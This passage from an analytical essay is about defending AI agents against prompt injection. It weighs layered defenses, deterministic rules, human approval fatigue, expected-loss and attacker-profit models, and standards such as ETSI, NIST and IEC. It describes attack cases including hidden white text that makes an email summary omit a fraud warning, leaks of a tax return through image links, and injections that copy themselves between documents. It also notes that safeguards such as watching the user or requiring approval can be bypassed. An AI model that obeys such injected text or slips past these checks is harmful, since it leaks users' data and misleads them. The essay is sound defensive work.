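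Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any system that matters, so an agent without B should be able to act only in an environment like a tight sandbox. By that definition, the agent editing the web page has all three properties. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk". The reply makes the rule consistent, but developers must still decide which systems matter, and they may get that wrong.

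The combination of A and B can also cause harm, because such an agent can give its own user false information, as Meta acknowledges.

### What several layers add up to

Suppose an email assistant has a trained model, a detector and a critic, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1% of attacks. If the same attacks beat all three, 10% get through. In general:

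P(all miss) = P(model misses) × P(detector misses, given that the model missed) × P(critic misses, given that both missed)

Testing each layer separately doesn't reveal the last two terms. The table shows how much they matter if a certain share of attacks beats every layer and the layers fail independently on the rest. In every row, each layer misses 10% of attacks when tested alone.

| Share of attacks that beat every layer | Share that gets past all three |
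|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% |

If one attack in a hundred gets past every layer, the defense is about ten times weaker than it would be if the layers failed independently. An attacker who knows how to write such attacks will send only those, and the layers will barely help.

There is some evidence that filters and models fail on the same attacks. OpenAI says that filters on incoming text usually miss fully developed attacks that resemble social engineering, and many of the attacks that still succeeded against the SecPO model were of that kind. In the LLMail-Inject contest, however, the detectors and the model complemented each other, since emails that evaded the detectors were less likely to trigger the tool call.

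Layers are less likely to fail together if they receive different inputs, which is a good reason to hide web pages from Chrome's critic. However, Google built both the critic and the planning model with Gemini, so they may share some weaknesses.

A deterministic check lowers the attack success rate only for the outcomes it covers. Suppose 600 of 1,000 attacks try to email private data to a stranger, 400 try to distort a summary, and the other layers miss 10% of each kind. Then 60 thefts and 40 distortions succeed. Adding a rule that blocks email to unapproved addresses stops all 60 thefts but none of the distortions, so the overall success rate falls from 10% to 4%. If all the attackers then switch to distorting summaries, the rate returns to 10%, though a false summary usually does less damage than a stolen tax return.

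### Dividing the work in an email assistant

For an email assistant, the work could be divided like this:

| Attacker's goal | What code can enforce | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Send the tax return to a stranger | No mail to unapproved addresses | Nothing, if the list is right |
| Leak it through an image link | No images from unapproved servers | Nothing, if the list is right |
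| Send a phishing link to a colleague | No links copied from strangers' mail | Avoid writing a misleading message without a link |
| Send the CEO a resignation letter | No message without the user's approval | Recognize that the user never asked to resign |
| Hide a fraud warning from the user | Show the original emails beside the summary | Include the warning |

The last row is the hardest to handle with code. If an attacker uses white text to tell the assistant to leave out the bank's fraud warning, the result is an ordinary summary that goes to the right person, and no rule about addresses or permissions applies. A quarantined model could leave the warning out too. Showing the original emails lets the user check, but most people ask for a summary so they don't have to read everything.

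A misleading summary can also lead to harm the rules were meant to prevent. If the assistant repeats the false notice about the accountant's address as fact, the user may approve that address and send the tax return there. A model that reported the change as an unverified claim would reduce this risk.

Training also reduces the number of approval requests the user sees, because a model that rarely follows injected instructions will rarely propose an action the rules forbid. Microsoft suggests also telling the agent about the labels and policies, so that it can plan actions the policies allow.

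### Human approval wears out

Microsoft's developer guide *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* describes checking risky actions with the user as the last line of defense. But in *Information-flow control*, Microsoft says that this "scales poorly, erodes vigilance" and takes away the autonomy that makes agents useful. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

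In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people asked to approve actions as they came up allowed 96 of the 238 that went beyond the task (40.3%). If other defenses let 1% of attacks reach reviewers like these, about 0.4% of all attacks would succeed.

In the study's initial sample of 94 people, those who wrote permission policies in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who were asked each time. Only 16 people wrote policies, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

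Reviewers of AI-written code also seem to relax with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers' early and late decisions about code that agents submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while the effort reviewers put into comments fell. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload is the best explanation, though some reviewers may have had good reason to trust the agents more.

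Asking users to approve whole plans instead of individual actions may make their review more effective. Claude Code users approve nearly all individual permission requests, but according to the website Hyrax, they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. The difference suggests that they read plans more carefully, although they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it looks dangerous.

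Code can also limit how often an agent asks for approval. In one configuration simulated by Aljumaily and colleagues, limiting the agent to one approval request per task, rather than allowing unlimited requests, reduced the average harm caused by a hijacked model from 0.24 to 0.04 on their 10-point scale. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 96.9% to 96.4%.

Safeguards that require the user to watch the agent may not work as described. OpenAI said in October 2025 that the agent in its Atlas browser would pause on sensitive sites if the user looked away from the tab. Willison tested this on GitHub and a banking site, and the agent kept working after he switched to another application.

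### Which layer may fail without harm

The vendors agree that some injections will succeed, but they disagree about how much should depend on the model. In the FIDES example, a fooled model can't post the passwords. But if the developer labels `.env` as public by mistake, the passwords stay secret only if the model resists the footer. People who put architecture first want a fooled model to be harmless, and they treat the wrong label as a bug to fix. Those who put training first worry less about gaps in the rules, because they expect the model to be fooled so rarely that few attackers will reach those gaps.

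OpenAI's products rely more on training, although the company also says systems should limit the damage from a successful attack. Its strictest limits are optional, and it plans to remove the "Elevated Risk" labels from features once security advances reduce the danger enough. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human agent, but says using one won't always be feasible or affordable.

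Willison worries that the phrase "defense in depth" creates a false sense of security, because someone will eventually get through defenses that only make an attack harder. That objection is strongest when every layer is probabilistic. Deterministic limits can prevent theft and unauthorized payments, but a distorted summary breaks no rule that code can check, so even the strictest of these products still depends on the model to summarize accurately.

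## What residual attack rate is acceptable

Some attacks will get through even the strictest of these products, so anyone who deploys an agent has to decide how many successful attacks they can tolerate. People who argue over whether a 1% attack success rate is good enough often skip this step.

### Expected loss

The simplest approach is to estimate the expected loss:

expected loss = hostile items met × success rate × damage per success

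A hypothetical email assistant has a million users and reads ten untrusted items a day for each of them. One item in 100,000 is hostile, so the assistant receives 100 attacks a day. If 1% of attacks succeed, one succeeds each day. If better training cuts the rate to 0.01%, about four succeed each year.

Suppose each success costs the victim $2,000:

| Success rate | Successes a year | Total loss a year | Average loss per user |
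|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 365 | $730,000 | 73 cents |
| 0.1% | 37 | $73,000 | 7 cents |
| 0.01% | 4 | $7,300 | under 1 cent |

On these numbers, a 1% success rate costs the average user 73 cents a year, which most people would pay for an assistant that saves them hours of work. But almost all users lose nothing, while up to 365 lose $2,000 each, so the rate is much easier to defend if the company reimburses the victims.

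Nobody knows these inputs precisely. In Anthropic's coding tests, the success rate against Opus 5 ranged from under 1% to over 90%, depending on the attacker. The share of hostile items is just as uncertain. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites a report by the security vendor Check Point, in which detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to almost 1% of the prompts the company observed. Those detections may include false alarms and tests, and Check Point's customers may not be typical. Still, if 1% of the items in the example were hostile, the assistant would face 100,000 attacks a day, and at a 1% success rate, 1,000 of them would succeed.

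### How attackers respond

The example also treats the number of attacks as fixed, like the number of storms in a year. Attackers who want money will send more hostile email if it pays. Their average profit per email is

success rate × gain per success − cost per email

Suppose a hostile email costs a tenth of a cent to send and a success is worth $500 to the attacker. At a 1% success rate, each email brings in $5 on average. At 0.01% it brings in 5 cents, which is still 50 times what it cost. The hundredfold improvement gives this attacker no reason to stop. If attackers responded by sending 100 times as many emails, the assistant would be back to one successful attack a day.

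The attack stops paying when the success rate falls below the cost divided by the gain, which here is 0.0002%, or two in a million. Below that point, attackers who are in it for the money should mostly give up, and the number of hostile items should fall as well. An improvement that crosses the break-even point can therefore be worth far more than the expected-loss formula suggests, and one that stops short of it may be worth less. (Spies and vandals may not care about the profit.)

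A defender can also raise the break-even rate, either by making attacks more expensive or by limiting what a successful attacker gains. A successful attack on the SecPO model cost $35 on average, which won't deter someone who stands to gain $500, especially if the same text works on many users. But if a rule in the software limits the gain to $5, the break-even rate rises to 0.02%. Attacks that succeed 0.01% of the time are then unprofitable, though they would be profitable if the gain were $500. This is a good argument for combining the two kinds of defense, since a limit on the damage from each attack may also make an imperfect model robust enough.

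### Why the average is a poor guide

An average of one success a day can arise in very different ways. If each of the 100 daily attacks has an independent 1% chance, the yearly total will nearly always be between about 325 and 405. The average is the same if every attack fails on 99 days out of 100 and all 100 succeed on the remaining day because somebody has found a wording that works on every user.

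The second pattern is much more dangerous, because an attacker who notices that the wording works will send more than 100 emails. If they email all million users before the company reacts, the loss is $2 billion, at $2,000 per user. Failures like this are plausible because every copy of the assistant shares the same weights. Injections that copy themselves from one document to another, like those Håkon Måløy demonstrated with Microsoft's Copilot, could spread without the attacker sending anything more.

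Rare disasters create a similar problem. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $730 million has an expected annual loss of $730,000, the same as the top row of the table. A large company can pay $730,000 every year, but losing $730 million at once might bankrupt it and leave it unable to reimburse anyone. The company would also probably see no sign of the danger for years, so a clean record would be weak evidence of safety.

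For these reasons, a company needs to limit its losses on the worst plausible day as well as its average loss. Ordinary code can help. For example, the mail service could hold messages if assistants belonging to more than ten users try to send files to the same new address within an hour. An attacker could evade this rule by using many addresses, but would have to plan for it. The rule also doesn't depend on the model recognizing the attack.

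### Zero, or as low as reasonably practicable

Willison's comparison with SQL injection implies a target of zero successful attacks. That is reasonable for outcomes that code can rule out, such as sending a tax return to an unapproved address. But no developer can currently promise that a model will never write a distorted summary of a stranger's email. A target of zero would therefore rule out offering such summaries, which seems too strict for most people's mail.

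British workplace safety law has a more flexible standard. Employers must make risks *as low as reasonably practicable*, which means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In the invented example, cutting the success rate from 1% to 0.01% prevents about $723,000 of losses a year, so the company should clearly do it if the extra training costs $200,000 a year. Spending another $200,000 a year to go from 0.01% to 0.001% would cost about 30 times the $6,600 or so of further losses it prevents, and the company could reasonably stop.

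This standard tightens automatically as defenses get cheaper, but it is only as reliable as the estimate of expected loss. A company that assumes a fixed number of attacks will stop improving its defenses too early if the next improvement would have made attacks unprofitable. It may also count its own costs more carefully than its users' losses.

### A limit for each kind of action

The acceptable rate can also depend on what the agent is about to do. Suppose a company will accept an expected loss of $100 a day from each kind of action, and attackers aim 100 hostile items a day at each. The success rate must then be no higher than 1 divided by the damage in dollars. The last column uses the 3/*n* rule to show roughly how many independent attacks would all have to fail before a tester could claim that rate with 95% confidence:

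| Action (invented figures) | Damage per success | Highest acceptable rate | Failed attacks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a false calendar entry | $10 | 10% | 30 |
| Giving an undeserved refund | $50 | 2% | 150 |
| Leaking a tax return | $2,000 | 0.05% | 6,000 |
| Making a bank transfer | $100,000 | 0.001% | 300,000 |

For calendar entries and small refunds, a well-trained model could plausibly meet the limit, and a tester could check that it does. For bank transfers, the tester would need 300,000 varied attacks to check, so it makes more sense to reduce the damage an attack can do, for instance by having the bank's software refuse large transfers to new accounts.

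This seems the most sensible of the proposed standards, because it doesn't apply one acceptable attack rate to harms that differ by a factor of 10,000. However, someone has to estimate the monetary harm of each action, which is easy for refunds and much harder for private medical records. An attacker may also be able to combine several less harmful actions into a very harmful one.

### No worse than a person

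OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams. Its *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering, which works by misleading somebody rather than by breaking software. This suggests another standard, under which an agent is acceptable if attackers fool it no more often than they would fool a competent employee.

The comparison to a human employee has merit. OpenAI points out that to catch the best attacks, a filter has to detect a lie, often without the context it needs. Businesses have long employed people who sometimes believe lies, and they limit the damage with controls such as a cap on the refunds a customer-service worker can give. OpenAI advises developers to build the controls they would place on a human in the same job. This is close to the view of people who put architecture first, since it assumes the worker will be fooled.

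The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison between agents and people misleading, and there are good reasons to agree. People don't read white text on a white background, or forward their inbox because a web page contains instructions to do so. An attacker can often rehearse on a copy of an agent, which is impossible with an employee. And a trick that works on one employee may fail on the next, whereas a company's agents may all fail together.

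Agents also read far more than people do. If an employee opens 20 web pages a day and an agent opens 500, attackers who fool both at the same rate per page will succeed 25 times as often against the agent. A fair comparison would count successes per task or per day.

Anthropic's study of auto mode shows that this standard can guarantee little, because an agent can easily outperform distracted humans on average and still fail against one skilled attacker. Auto mode did far better than the human testers, but Johann Rehberger still got past it in most of his attempts.

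Unlike the customer-service worker, somebody using an AI browser at home has no employer who designed the controls. OpenAI advises Atlas users to stay logged out of websites when a task doesn't need an account, to give narrow instructions and to check confirmation requests carefully. These precautions are sensible, but they leave much of the work to the user. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes the security researcher Charlie Eriksen, who doubted that the tradeoff made sense yet for everyday users. Eriksen thought automated attack-hunting could catch obvious failures without changing the underlying problem. OpenAI has since published much lower attack success rates, so Eriksen's doubt about the tradeoff deserves another look. Lower rates don't address Eriksen's other complaint, that agents lack a clear permission model.

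### Official guidance sets no number

The National Cyber Security Centre advises designers to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable before they build the system. If it isn't, David C writes, the task "may not be a good use case for LLMs". To judge the impact, a designer should imagine giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools, which amounts to assuming that every attack succeeds and asking whether the damage would be tolerable. It probably would be for an assistant that can only draft replies, but not for one that can move money without limit, however rarely the model fails. David C also wants the people responsible for the risk to understand that no product can remove it completely.

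David C links this advice to a specification from ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (TS 104 223, 2025) requires developers and operators to design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks. An AI system's permissions on other systems must be limited to what it needs. If developers can't resolve a threat, they must tell the operators, who must tell the users. The document acknowledges that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems after these measures.

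The ETSI specification gives no acceptable attack rate. Operators choose controls by weighing factors such as cost, in line with "their corporate risk tolerance". This is more permissive than the British safety standard, because a company with a high tolerance for risk can stop adding controls sooner. The company also sets that tolerance itself, even though its users may bear the losses. ETSI kept these provisions when it turned the specification into a full European Standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. National standards bodies had until the end of September 2026 to adopt it.

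OWASP (2026), a nonprofit whose lists of software risks are widely used, published a new top ten for language-model applications in August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection came first again, although it wouldn't have made the list if OWASP had ranked risks by recorded incidents. OWASP says the public count understates the risk because security teams work hard to stop injections. That may be right, but the count would also be low if few people were attacking. OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's defenses, and to restrict what the model can do and where its outputs can go. The article doesn't mention an acceptable attack rate.

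In January 2026, the AI center at NIST, the US standards agency, asked for advice on measuring and improving the security of agents (CAISI, 2026). *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) counts more than 80 substantive replies. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, with comments open until December 18. The agency describes the draft as a common language for future standards, and its announcement mentions no numerical limit.

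In June, NIST announced a mathematical proof based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems. It says the proof supports a security model in which developers continuously monitor and update AI systems (NIST, 2026). ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model and retest it. If regulators set a maximum attack rate, a single test before release won't be enough to show that a product meets it.

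### Why failure rates from safety engineering don't carry over

Engineers in other fields work to numerical limits. IEC 61508, the main international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, has four *safety integrity levels*. For an emergency shutoff that operates only occasionally, level 3 means that it fails on average between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 times that it is needed. An attack success rate of 0.05% is within that range, but it doesn't necessarily make a model as reliable as a level 3 shutoff.

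The shutoff's failure rate and a model's residual attack rate mean different things. An engineer calculates the shutoff's rate from how often its parts wear out or break at random. A valve doesn't become more likely to stick because somebody would profit from it, and emergencies don't become more frequent because the valve sometimes fails. But an attacker can choose inputs that make a model fail, and can send more of them once they work.

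IEC 61508 treats design mistakes differently from random hardware faults. A software bug causes the same failure in every copy of the product whenever the same conditions arise, so the standard relies mainly on careful development and testing to prevent such mistakes instead of calculating a failure rate for them. A model's weakness to a particular injection is much more like a software bug than a random hardware fault, even if randomness in the model's output means the injection works only some of the time.

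IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, grades protection by the kind of attacker it must withstand. Its levels run from accidental misuse to deliberate attacks by people with sophisticated methods, extensive resources and high motivation. A security target for an agent could also specify the attacker. For example, a company might require that an attacker with a month, $10,000 and their own copy of the agent can't steal a single tax return. Testers could attack the agent within those limits, and a buyer would learn more from the result than from a claim that 99.9% of attacks fail.
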